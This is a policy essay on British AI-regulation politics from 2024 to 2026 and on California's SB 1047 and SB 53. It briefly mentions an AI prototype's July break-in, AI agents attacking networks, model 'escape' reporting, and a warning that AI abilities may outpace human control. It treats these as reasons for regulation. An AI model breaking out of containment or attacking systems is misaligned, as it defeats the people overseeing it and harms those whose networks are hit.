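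Kyle's timetable was unclear. He said legislation would come within the next year. According to the *Financial Times*, he added that MPs would see the bill in the current parliament, which could last until 2029. Tech Monitor reported that he would present it in the current parliamentary session, which ended in spring 2026. A bill that did not appear in 2025 would have been late only under the first of these timetables.

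In October 2024 the junior AI minister, Feryal Clark, told MPs that a "full public consultation" would begin "shortly", according to Stephenson Harwood. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* records that the government also used the word "shortly" in its formal reply to a report by the science committee. A&O Shearman's *UK Government response to report on governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports that ministers agreed in that reply that Britain needed AI-specific legislation, and said they would consult on how to define the most powerful models. In June 2026 a Labour peer was still asking when the consultation would start.

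Ministers repeated the commitment through the winter. Clark did so in a written answer on 15 January 2025, which the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces. The firmest statement came on 3 February, when Kyle (2025) dropped the hedge from the King's Speech and told Parliament in a written statement that "we will deliver on our manifesto commitment". He described the planned law as "highly targeted legislation" that would build on the companies' voluntary promises and strengthen AISI.

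### Delay, by anonymous briefing

Later that month *The Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed the bill. It relied on three unnamed Labour sources, according to City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays*. They said the bill, expected before Christmas 2024, would not appear until at least summer 2025 because ministers wanted to stay in step with Donald Trump's administration and feared deterring American investors.

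Officially, the government's position had not changed. A spokesperson replied that ministers were refining their proposals and would launch a consultation "in due course". This phrase replaced the earlier "shortly", and in Whitehall it usually means that nobody has set a date. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) quotes a March statement in which the department said it was "clear in its ambition to bring forward AI legislation" and that its proposals would encourage innovation and investment.

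Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the science committee, believed in late 2024 that the bill was coming soon. By March she was worried enough that her committee asked the science minister, Patrick Vallance, whether the bill's absence was a response to American criticism of European regulation. It was unusual for a senior MP from the governing party to raise this suspicion under her own name.

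The government had meanwhile changed the name and emphasis of the body at the centre of the bill. On 24 February, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that he was renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said the new name better described what its staff had always worked on, and he linked the change to national security and protecting the public from crime. The renamed institute went on testing models. The change did not rule out a statute, since a government can give legal powers to a security body as easily as to a safety body.

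### From a short bill to a comprehensive one

In June 2025 the plan changed. *The Guardian* reported that Kyle now intended to introduce a "comprehensive" AI bill in the next session of Parliament. TechMarketView (2025) treats this as confirmed by Kyle. Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill* cites unnamed sources who said that the King's Speech opening that session might not take place until May 2026. The new bill would cover copyright as well as safety.

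By agreeing to add other subjects to the bill, ministers reversed what Kyle had told the industry a few months before. The short bill would have covered only testing and regulated a few large companies. A comprehensive bill would also have to settle whether AI companies could train their models on books, music and journalism without permission, and the creative industries and the technology companies disagreed sharply about that.

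Clark had given an early sign of the difficulty in September 2024, when she told the Labour conference that she was preparing legislation on copyright and AI. She then clarified that the government was only holding round-table talks with both sides, according to Taylor Wessing's *New UK government new AI legislation* (2024). In the spring of 2025 the House of Lords repeatedly amended an unrelated data bill to make AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they had used. The government had the Commons remove the amendments each time, and the bill passed in June. Promising to deal with copyright in a later AI bill helped ministers through that dispute, but it tied frontier safety to a much harder negotiation.

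Kyle moved to another department in September 2025, and Liz Kendall replaced him. By November ministers would no longer confirm that a bill was coming. When a peer asked about AI legislation on 17 November, a minister said the government did "not speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary Sessions" and could not confirm the timing of any bill, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025).

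Kendall gave evidence to the science committee on 3 December, exactly a year after Kyle. She said at the start, "My No. 1 priority is growth," and described her priorities as "completely in alignment" with her predecessor's, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Secretary of State* (2025). None of the three priorities she listed was frontier safety. The third included keeping children safe online, and the only new AI law she discussed in public that day would have served that purpose. *UK could need specific AI chatbot regulation, tech minister tells lawmakers* (Hersey, 2025) reported her saying that existing online safety law might not cover every chatbot and that new legislation could be required.

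MPs disagreed about what Kendall had said about a general bill. Onwurah recalled a week later that Kendall had promised to legislate where there was a need but "did not commit to an AI Bill". Ben Spencer, who spoke for the Conservatives, said she had suggested that there would be no generally applicable AI legislation in this Parliament. Onwurah's milder account is the safer one because, unlike Spencer, she had no interest in making the government look inconsistent. By both accounts, the technology secretary had stopped promising the law in her party's manifesto.

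In a debate on AI safety on 10 December 2025, Anneliese Dodds, a former Labour minister, asked for a timetable for an AI bill (Hansard, 2025). She also asked whether it would require companies to have frontier models evaluated before release, the requirement at the core of Kyle's short bill. Kanishka Narayan, the junior minister responsible for AI, replied that the government "do not speculate on legislation". He said he would keep Parliament informed about the timing of "any consultation" that came before "any legislation", although ministers had promised both a consultation and a bill a year earlier.

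Narayan's answer followed normal practice, since governments usually keep the contents of a King's Speech private until the day. But Kyle had talked about the next session's AI bill only six months before. Narayan also said that the "vast majority" of AI should be regulated at the point of use. He praised AISI's voluntary testing but did not say whether the government still intended to make it compulsory.

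### The 2026 King's Speech and the June debate

The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill for that session, although the government had promised two years earlier to put new duties on AI developers. The measure that affected AI most directly was a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let businesses, including those that use AI, test new products under relaxed rules, in what regulators call a sandbox. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, pointed out that a successful trial could lead to the permanent removal of the rules it had relaxed.

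On 4 June Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative who has long campaigned for AI regulation, led a short debate in the Lords on the case for a cross-sector AI bill. Hansard shows that most speakers wanted some form of legislation but differed widely on what it should do. Lord Holmes asked for a set of statutory principles covering every use of AI. Baroness Harding, another Conservative, preferred a commission like the one on human embryology in the 1980s. Baroness Alexander, from the government's side, asked about compulsory testing of high-risk models before release.

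Lord Watson, also from Labour, said the government had committed itself in 2024 to binding regulation of the developers of the most powerful models. He hoped the minister would explain why it had dropped this in favour of regulation at the point of use. Lord Clement-Jones called the pledge "a manifesto commitment abandoned without explanation".

Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government, did not address the point in her main speech. As she was about to finish, Lord Harper, a former Conservative cabinet minister, asked her to use the remaining seven minutes to explain why the government had changed its approach. She repeated her arguments for leaving AI to each sector's regulators.

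Those arguments do not explain a change of mind, because they applied equally in 2024, when ministers made them alongside the promise to legislate. Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records a minister telling the Lords on 21 November 2024 that the government would impose binding requirements on a handful of developers, and also that it wanted to avoid new rules for people using AI in particular sectors. The original policy was to regulate a few developers directly and leave everyone else to the existing regulators. By June 2026, only the reliance on existing regulators remained.

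Lord Harper made the question easier to avoid by describing the original commitment as a promise of cross-sector legislation, which it had never been. Baroness Lloyd's reply was a reasonable argument against such legislation, but it did not answer Lord Watson.

The promise to make AISI independent had disappeared too. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer (one who belongs to no party), warned that a future government could close the institute overnight because it was still a unit within a department. He had proposed a private member's bill to establish the institute in law, but the bill was not drawn in the ballot for debating time. Baroness Lloyd praised the institute and promised it the funding it needed, but did not offer to establish it in law.

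### Why the government retreated

No minister has publicly explained why the government dropped the short bill. Journalists have most often reported that it wanted to stay close to Washington, but this explanation comes from unnamed sources, and the strongest evidence for it is the timing. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the US vice-president, JD Vance, attacked excessive regulation, and Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration that more than 60 countries had endorsed. Within weeks, the sources told *The Guardian* about the delay. Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025) adds that Britain and the United States had both signed the Council of Europe's AI convention when Joe Biden was president, so Britain had also moved with American policy when it favoured regulation. Peter Mandelson, then ambassador in Washington,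 was drafting proposals to make Britain the main hub for American AI investment. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* also attributes the repeated delays to fear of an American backlash.

Some of the evidence points the other way. The government's stated objection to the Paris declaration was that it lacked practical detail and said too little about national security, which is hardly an argument against a law on dangerous models. The bill had also missed its first expected date, Christmas 2024, before Trump took office. And Kyle made his firmest promise two weeks after the inauguration, when he knew perfectly well who was president. Washington probably explains why the delay lengthened in early 2025, but the bill seems to have been in some trouble already. As a reason for continuing to wait, it was weaker by the time of the Lords debate, since that same week Trump had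 set up a system for federal vetting of powerful new models before their release. (Two peers who mentioned it disagreed about whether it was compulsory.)

Growth is the best-supported explanation, although ministers presented it as a priority and not as a reason for dropping the bill. In December 2024 Kyle told MPs that £24.3 billion of the £63 billion pledged at a recent investment summit was directly related to AI, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024). A government that measures its success by such pledges has an obvious reason to avoid annoying the companies that make them. But Labour's manifesto also put growth first and still promised the law. Ministers later came to think the law would do more damage to their aims. Since most of the companies were American, this explanation is hard to separate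 from the one about Washington. TechMarketView describes both fears, that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies and that scrutiny of American firms would harm relations with the US government.

The copyright dispute explains why ministers changed their plan in June 2025 better than it explains why no bill was introduced. It gave them a reason to replace a short bill with a long one, which was bound to take more time. But they had no reason to delay the testing duty, which was unrelated to copyright and which they could have passed separately. Kyle had designed the short bill to avoid this kind of delay.

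Lack of parliamentary time is the weakest explanation. The first session lasted almost two years, about twice the usual length, and a bill to put existing agreements into law and reorganise one institute would have been short. In the next session, ministers chose to make room for 37 other bills instead.

They could do so with little political damage because the companies kept cooperating. AISI went on testing new models without a statute, so dropping the bill caused no failure that opponents could point to. But introducing it risked an immediate quarrel with investors and possibly with the White House. Most likely, though the evidence comes partly from anonymous sources, this calculation stopped the short bill in early 2025, copyright then made its replacement too contentious to draft quickly, and a new technology secretary with other priorities saw no need to revive either.

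## Britain since July 2026: ministers keep legislation as an option

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, and within weeks his ministers were talking about AI legislation again. They said they could legislate if they had to, but did not say what would lead them to do so. They did not revive Labour's 2024 promise of binding rules for the leading developers.

Kanishka Narayan stayed on as AI minister and now attends Cabinet meetings. Burnham later admitted he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister there, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. The technology department no longer exists, and Narayan works across the Cabinet Office and an enlarged business department led by Jonathan Reynolds.

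Narayan had explained his thinking to the Business and Trade Committee on 8 July, shortly before the change of prime minister (*Oral evidence*, 2026). Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat, asked whether it was satisfactory that AISI had no legal power to make companies submit models for testing. Narayan answered that, to his knowledge, no country outside the United States had obtained models before release by passing a law. He said Britain had obtained them from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI because AISI was good at testing. He was "not at all ruling out" a statute at some point, but said anyone proposing one had to show it would work better than the "very tenuous ability" Britain already had.

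Maynard objected that Britain could not stop a dangerous release even if AISI found a problem. Narayan agreed and added that Britain could not stop capable Chinese models from spreading either, so it had to strengthen its defences as well as test models.

### The August threat and the loss of access

In August Narayan went a little further. He told Reuters that ministers would consider regulation if the voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public, according to a summary of the interview in IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. He also said that ministers cared about safety outcomes and were not committed to a single way of achieving them. This threat was conditional but vague. In the remarks that IBTimes UK reports, he set no deadline and named no specific event that would lead ministers to legislate, such as a developer refusing a test, releasing a model against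 AISI's advice, or failing to report an escape within a set number of days.

Voluntary testing before release would not have covered the prototype behind the July break-in, which was already an argument that such testing fell short. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, raised the issue in a letter to Narayan on 4 September (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were sufficient after the break-in, or was considering statutory requirements.

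By then the testing arrangement was in trouble. On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI examine it first. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told Liam Byrne, the chair of the business committee, that no organisation outside the United States had been able to see the model.

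Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. AISI probably lost only some of its access. It had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and ministers never confirmed that it had lost access more widely, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes.

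Burnham was at the United Nations in New York that week, offering Britain as an "honest broker" that could help countries agree on one set of global standards. Hours before he spoke, Donald Trump told the same assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control" for AI. LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports, without naming a source, that the British government had threatened developers with legislation to make them open about new models. If officials did make that threat, it was of little use against the problem they had in September, because the companies could hardly promise Britain full access while their own government was asking them to withhold it.

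More than 20 countries supported a Finnish-led declaration in favour of compulsory testing, but Burnham did not sign it. Darren Jones, a former Labour Cabinet minister, thought he should have. In Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, Jones suggested that AISI's special access to American models was one reason ministers wanted to stay aligned with Washington.

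On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited this to talks at the UN and a meeting of AI developers that King Charles had hosted in Scotland. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, which carries Bloomberg's report, calls the renewed testing a reversal of the American policy. Narayan was confident about the latest generation of models but did not promise that access would last, saying that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

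### "We will legislate wherever necessary"

Narayan made that announcement in a speech at Imperial College London, which also contained the government's strongest words on legislation so far: "We will use every power at our disposal. We will legislate wherever necessary." Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats* also quotes the sentence before these, which was about making Britain one of the hardest countries in the world to attack using AI. He was promising whatever laws Britain's cyber defences needed, although the words sound like a warning to AI developers when quoted alone. Those laws might include duties on developers, but he did not say so, or explain who would decide what was necessary or how.

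His firm commitments were mostly about the government's own systems. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, would lead a programme across departments to strengthen them. The government would build on two pilot schemes that had used frontier AI to find and deal with more than 1,000 vulnerabilities. Officials would also draw up procedures for incidents involving AI agents, including how to contain an agent and help the people it had affected, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*.

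He was much more tentative about new legal duties. He said the government would "explore" strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, and would look at how organisations could identify and report near misses. He told developers not to release a system whose risks they could not control, but proposed no penalty for releasing one anyway.

Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and data policy, said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that stronger protections would only be "considered" and near-miss reporting only "looked at". She said there was no timetable, no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers. She also warned that any reporting duty might apply only to the victims of an incident.

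Her last point is the most important. The bill sets security rules for essential services such as hospitals, energy and water, and requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network, the hospital would have to report the attack but might not know whose agent was responsible. Hugging Face was in this position in July. A developer can check its own logs, so a duty to report would be more useful if it covered developers too.

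Some peers tried to use the bill to go further. Lord Tarassenko, who had already tried to establish AISI in law, proposed three amendments linked to legal powers for the institute. Lord Birt proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience that could recommend extending the rules to new sectors. The government was rejecting a single regulator, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

On 1 December Downing Street announced a further amendment of its own, which would commit the government to review whether the bill's rules should cover government services. The question was sensible, since a cyberattack had disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions a week earlier. The amendment would not require AI developers to do anything.

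### The business committee's alternative

The Commons business committee had meanwhile been questioning the industry. It invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to a hearing on 13 October, the day after Narayan's speech. In November it published *Guardrails for Growth: Making AI Safe*, which calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. SCL, a society for technology lawyers, lists the ten weaknesses that the committee wants ministers to address:

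1. The law does not define which harms and levels of risk are unacceptable.
2. The state has no statutory power to obtain access to models.
3. Nobody independent has to verify what developers claim about safety.
4. Controls on training, testing, internal use and containment are too weak.
5. Developers of high-risk systems do not have to complete an independently scrutinised safety assessment before releasing them.
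6. Developers do not have to report incidents and near misses.
7. The authorities cannot restrict or halt unsafe development or release.
8. There are too few safeguards for models that nobody can recall once people have copied them.
9. Liability is unclear, and injured people lack good routes to redress.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

The short bill that Peter Kyle described in 2024 would have dealt mainly with the second of these. The committee is asking for a full statutory regime, with duties that apply while a company is still developing a system. Such duties would cover an incident like OpenAI's in July if it happened in Britain.

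The plan centres on a new regulator, separate from AISI. It could require independent checks of a company's safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control. Ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept, because they answer to Parliament. AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules. If AISI found that a model could take over a defended company network, for instance, its scientists would not have to decide whether that was tolerable or order the developer to stop. The separation might also help AISI keep the companies' cooperation, since its staff could ask to see an unreleased model without having the power to ban it.

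Developers would have to give evaluators meaningful access and back up their safety claims with evidence. A material change in a system's abilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. Reassessment matters because a company can make a model more dangerous after release by connecting it to new tools or loosening its restrictions.

Some of the committee's evidence for all this came from the companies. Developers told MPs that they would not release an unsafe model, but they use different safety thresholds and each judges whether its own systems meet them. Former employees said that commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial incentives discourage staff from raising concerns. This is good evidence for independent checks and whistleblower protection, but weaker evidence for a power to stop training runs.

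The committee also argues that safeguards would help growth by giving small businesses the confidence to use AI. Using OECD productivity estimates, it calculates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. This figure does not show how much of the gain depends on a safety law. Blair McDougall, a business minister, gave some support for the link in July when he told the committee that companies' use of AI was often widespread but shallow, partly because of a lack of trust.

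A British regulator would also have less power over training than the committee's list implies. It could stop a training run in a British data centre, but its only way to stop one in Texas would be to threaten to keep the finished model off the British market. That threat would work only if the developer wanted British customers enough to comply.

In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights also called for a bill. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* called for a single AI regulator and rules covering the whole life of a system. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP behind the bill to ban superintelligence, chairs the committee. Its main concern is how AI decisions affect individuals, so its proposal covers far more companies than a frontier AI law would.

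Governments normally answer a select committee's report within two months, so an answer to *Guardrails for Growth* would be due by January 2027. Burnham and Reynolds both spoke about the subject before then.

### Burnham looks to the G20

On 30 November Burnham gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the other Commons committees, and read out parts of a letter from AISI. Its scientists wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence that this was speeding up. They were highly uncertain whether it would lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement. They believed, again with great uncertainty, that on the current course AI's abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

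Burnham called this a "tipping point" and said the Work and Pensions attackers had used AI tools. He also told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of this steep rise may be because organisations have become better at spotting AI's involvement.

His main response was to propose an international agreement on AI safety, the "Manchester Compact". He wants leaders of the G20, the group of large economies, to agree it at their summit on 27–28 November 2027, when Britain will hold the group's presidency. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails on which the compact would be based. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be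 able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and be kept from people who would misuse it.

The second and third guardrails are close to what the business committee wants Parliament to require. In Britain, though, Burnham only asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. Downing Street's account of his evidence contains no proposal for a law on AI developers and no conditions for introducing one.

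He did commit to chairing a new Cabinet committee on AI and to having AISI publish proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. The Budget had already set aside another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. AISI's budget is about eight times the roughly $10 million a year that its American counterpart receives, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Money and a prime minister's time are scarce, so these commitments are better evidence of the government's priorities than anything it has said about legislation.

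The compact is less certain. The G20 works by consensus and cannot make binding law, and its members include the United States, whose president had rejected global controls two months earlier. Even if Burnham succeeds, each country would have to decide whether to put the guardrails into its own law. The business committee had already warned ministers not to let the search for an international agreement delay safeguards at home.

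### Reynolds's case against a British law

Reynolds, the business secretary, made the plainest argument against legislating on 6 December. The day before, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, had suggested that developers must allow independent testing of their models. The BBC's Laura Kuenssberg asked Reynolds whether the government could change the law to force them to. He replied that if Britain did so and "lost access to the frontier models", it would be counterproductive, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. He suggested that supporters of a law wanted something "emotionally satisfying". He thought Britain should prepare for the risks, work with its partners and build up British AI companies.

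Reynolds was also asked that day about a global pause in AI development. He did not think it was possible at present, but added "I'm not ruling it out". LBC's *UK 'cannot put the brakes on AI' using domestic legislation* makes clear that he meant a pause that countries might one day carry out together, not a British law.

His argument has three premises. The first is that the frontier developers are abroad, mostly in the United States, with China some way behind. This is largely true. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American, and Narayan told MPs in July that none of the leading companies trained its models in Britain. Parliament therefore cannot control how they train models, and Reynolds is right that no single country could legislate for a global pause. But this does not prevent Britain from setting conditions for selling those models to British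 customers, as it already does with foreign medicines, cars and social media services.

The second premise is that a legal duty could lead developers to withhold their models. This is more plausible the more the duty would cost them relative to what they earn in Britain. Britain accounts for roughly 3% of the world economy. If a developer with revenue of $50 billion a year earned the same share of it in Britain, its British revenue would be $1.5 billion. It would be foolish to leave over a testing duty that cost $20 million a year. A duty that held up a model's worldwide release for a month could put about $4 billion of revenue at risk, and leaving might then be cheaper. But a British regulator would normally be able to delay only the British release, and a month of British revenue is about $125 million. The company would probably stay, and British users would sometimes get new models late.

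A duty to submit to tests that the companies already accept should burden them very little. Some of them also want legislation. In November, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published principles for AI laws that include testing, audits and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. He may prefer an American law to a British one, but it would be odd for his company to leave Britain over a milder version of what he has proposed.

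The European Union's binding duties partly test whether regulation drives AI companies away. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its multimodal Llama models in the EU, and Apple held back its AI features there until 2025. But those disputes were mainly about privacy and competition law, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025 and continued selling there. This record suggests that regulation can delay products, but gives little reason to expect that safety duties would drive the main developers out. Britain should be cautious about relying on it, because the EU has more than six times as many people and is a much harder market for a company to give up.

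Reynolds's warning is more convincing if it concerns AISI's early access to models rather than British customers' access to finished products. Companies can refuse to show AISI a model before release without losing many sales. As Narayan pointed out in July, no law outside the United States had secured this kind of access. But the events of September suggest that avoiding a law does not protect it either. Britain had no frontier AI law and the EU had one, but neither AISI nor anyone in the EU could test Mythos 5.1, because the model stayed inside the United States.

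Reynolds's argument is stronger if the danger is that Washington will withhold the models. AISI got its access back through diplomacy, and Trump might well treat a British law aimed at American companies as a hostile act. A statute would not protect Britain if he did, since a company that Britain required to share a model and the US government told not to would almost certainly obey the US government. This is a reason to discuss any testing duty with the US government first. Jones suggested something similar in September, when he urged Burnham to broker an agreement with the United States on compulsory testing.

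The last premise is that losing access would be worse than lacking a law. Reynolds said only that having rules and no one to regulate was "just as bad" as having all the companies and no rules. Taken literally, that is an argument for accepting some risk of losing access, because Britain now has the companies' models and no binding rules for their developers. He presumably meant that losing access would be worse, and he has a point about AISI's work. Its scientists cannot warn the National Cyber Security Centre about a model they have never seen, or help its developer fix the safeguards. But AISI still cannot stop a release, as Maynard pointed out in July.

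Several of the business committee's proposals would pose little risk to access. Britain could protect whistleblowers who work in London, clarify who pays when an AI system causes damage, or give AISI a statutory basis without compelling any company to hand over a model. A duty to report serious incidents affecting Britain would burden developers more, but far less than a power to stop them training. Reynolds's objection is strongest against that power and compulsory early access, and he did not explain why it should rule out the other proposals.

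His argument also weakens the threat Narayan made in August, which could influence companies only if they believed ministers were willing to legislate. Four months later, the business secretary said publicly that a law forcing companies to accept testing could hurt Britain. Companies considering refusing a test therefore have less reason to worry about the consequences.

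## California, New York and Illinois: from a vetoed bill to enacted laws

In 2024, while British ministers were promising a frontier AI law, California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it that February. In late August the Assembly approved the final text by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later. Within two years, California, New York and Illinois had all enacted weaker laws on the same subject.

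### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further) if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the compute thresholds every year, while the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

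Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol that the developer would be required to follow. The developer could not have released the model, or used it inside the company for anything other than training, evaluation and legal compliance, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and the attorney general could have asked for the unredacted report.

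The shutdown requirement covered training and every copy of the model under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. Companies that rent out very large computing clusters would also have had to identify any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model, and to have a way to cut that customer off.

The final text of the bill required developers to take reasonable care. This was narrower than liability for whatever anyone did with their models, which critics often said the bill would impose. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, and how its precautions compared with its competitors'. Only the attorney general could sue for a breach of the safety duties. The main penalty was up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used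 in training, or up to 30% for a repeat violation, so a developer that had spent $100 million on computing power would have faced up to $10 million and then up to $30 million. This penalty applied only if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, but the attorney general could also seek damages and court orders.

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules. After Anthropic asked for changes, Wiener dropped a planned AI regulator and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs.

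### Start-ups and open-weight models

The bill would have had little direct effect on start-ups, though many opponents said it would hurt them. A start-up that spent $90 million training its own model, or $9 million fine-tuning someone else's, would have been exempt, and any company that could spend $100 million on one model could also afford an auditor.

The better version of the objection is that the bill could have hurt small companies indirectly. Many of them build products on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Meta's Llama models were the best-known American example. If the bill had led Meta to stop publishing them, start-ups would have lost a source of free models they could adapt, even though the bill placed no duties on start-ups.

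Whether Meta would have had reason to stop depends on how the bill treated modified copies. The bill required a developer to consider the risk from a model's "derivatives" as well as the original, including copies that other people had modified cheaply. Anyone with the weights of an open model can remove much of its safety training for very little money, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A careful developer would therefore have had to assess its model as if the safeguards were gone. If the model without them could give serious help with a biological weapon, the developer probably could not have published it lawfully.

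Supporters could reply that this was the purpose of the bill, because publishing such a model cannot be undone. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, so a developer would not have violated it by releasing a model that only repeated textbook chemistry. But developers would have had to predict what a court would consider "unreasonable" after an accident nobody had foreseen, and cautious lawyers might well have advised them not to publish safe models.

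The objection about direct effects on start-ups was therefore weak, but the objection about open weights had merit for the most capable models. For those models, a law that holds developers responsible for foreseeable modifications cannot treat open and closed release equally, because a company that keeps the weights can still correct its mistakes.

### The veto as a signal

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom raised three main objections. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even basic functions, without considering whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. Finally, he wanted regulation to be based on evidence about how AI's abilities were developing.

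The second objection is a version of the argument for regulating AI at the point of use. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that if companies developed systems unsafely, later restrictions on how they were used would not help, because nobody could enforce the restrictions on users or on the systems themselves.

But Newsom also agreed with Wiener in the veto message that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and said that companies must adopt safety protocols. He thought a California-only law might well be justified, especially if Congress did not act. Companies could not reasonably conclude from the veto that the state would leave frontier AI unregulated.

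When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that he would work with a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed the bill. In a California State Senate press release, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, called the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety" and promised to keep campaigning.

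The veto message correctly signalled that California would legislate, but its objections were a poor guide to what the law would say. The first objection implied that the next bill should cover small but dangerous models, but the law Newsom signed a year later kept the same threshold of 10^26 operations and reserved most of its duties for companies with large revenues. It also left out the shutdown requirement, the annual audit and the duty of reasonable care, none of which he had criticised by name. The industry had objected to all or part of these, as the headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) suggests, and its objections were a better guide to the final law than his. By 2026 Newsom was promoting his own AI "kill switch".

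### How SB 53 differs

Li led the working group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court, and Jennifer Chayes, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended more transparency from developers, whistleblower protections, incident reporting and third-party checks. Wiener rewrote SB 53, a bill he had already introduced, to put much of this into law. The California State Assembly analysis describes the bill as "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". A legislative analysis of *SB 53* lists Economic Security California Action and Encode, which had both sponsored SB 1047, among the bill's sponsors.

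Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) compares with the earlier bill as follows:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | More than 10^26 operations, including later training |
| Companies | Any developer of a covered model | Most duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
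| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published summary of risk assessments |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Every year | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
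| Whistleblowers | All employees, and some contractors and advisers | Employees whose job is to manage the risk of serious incidents |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

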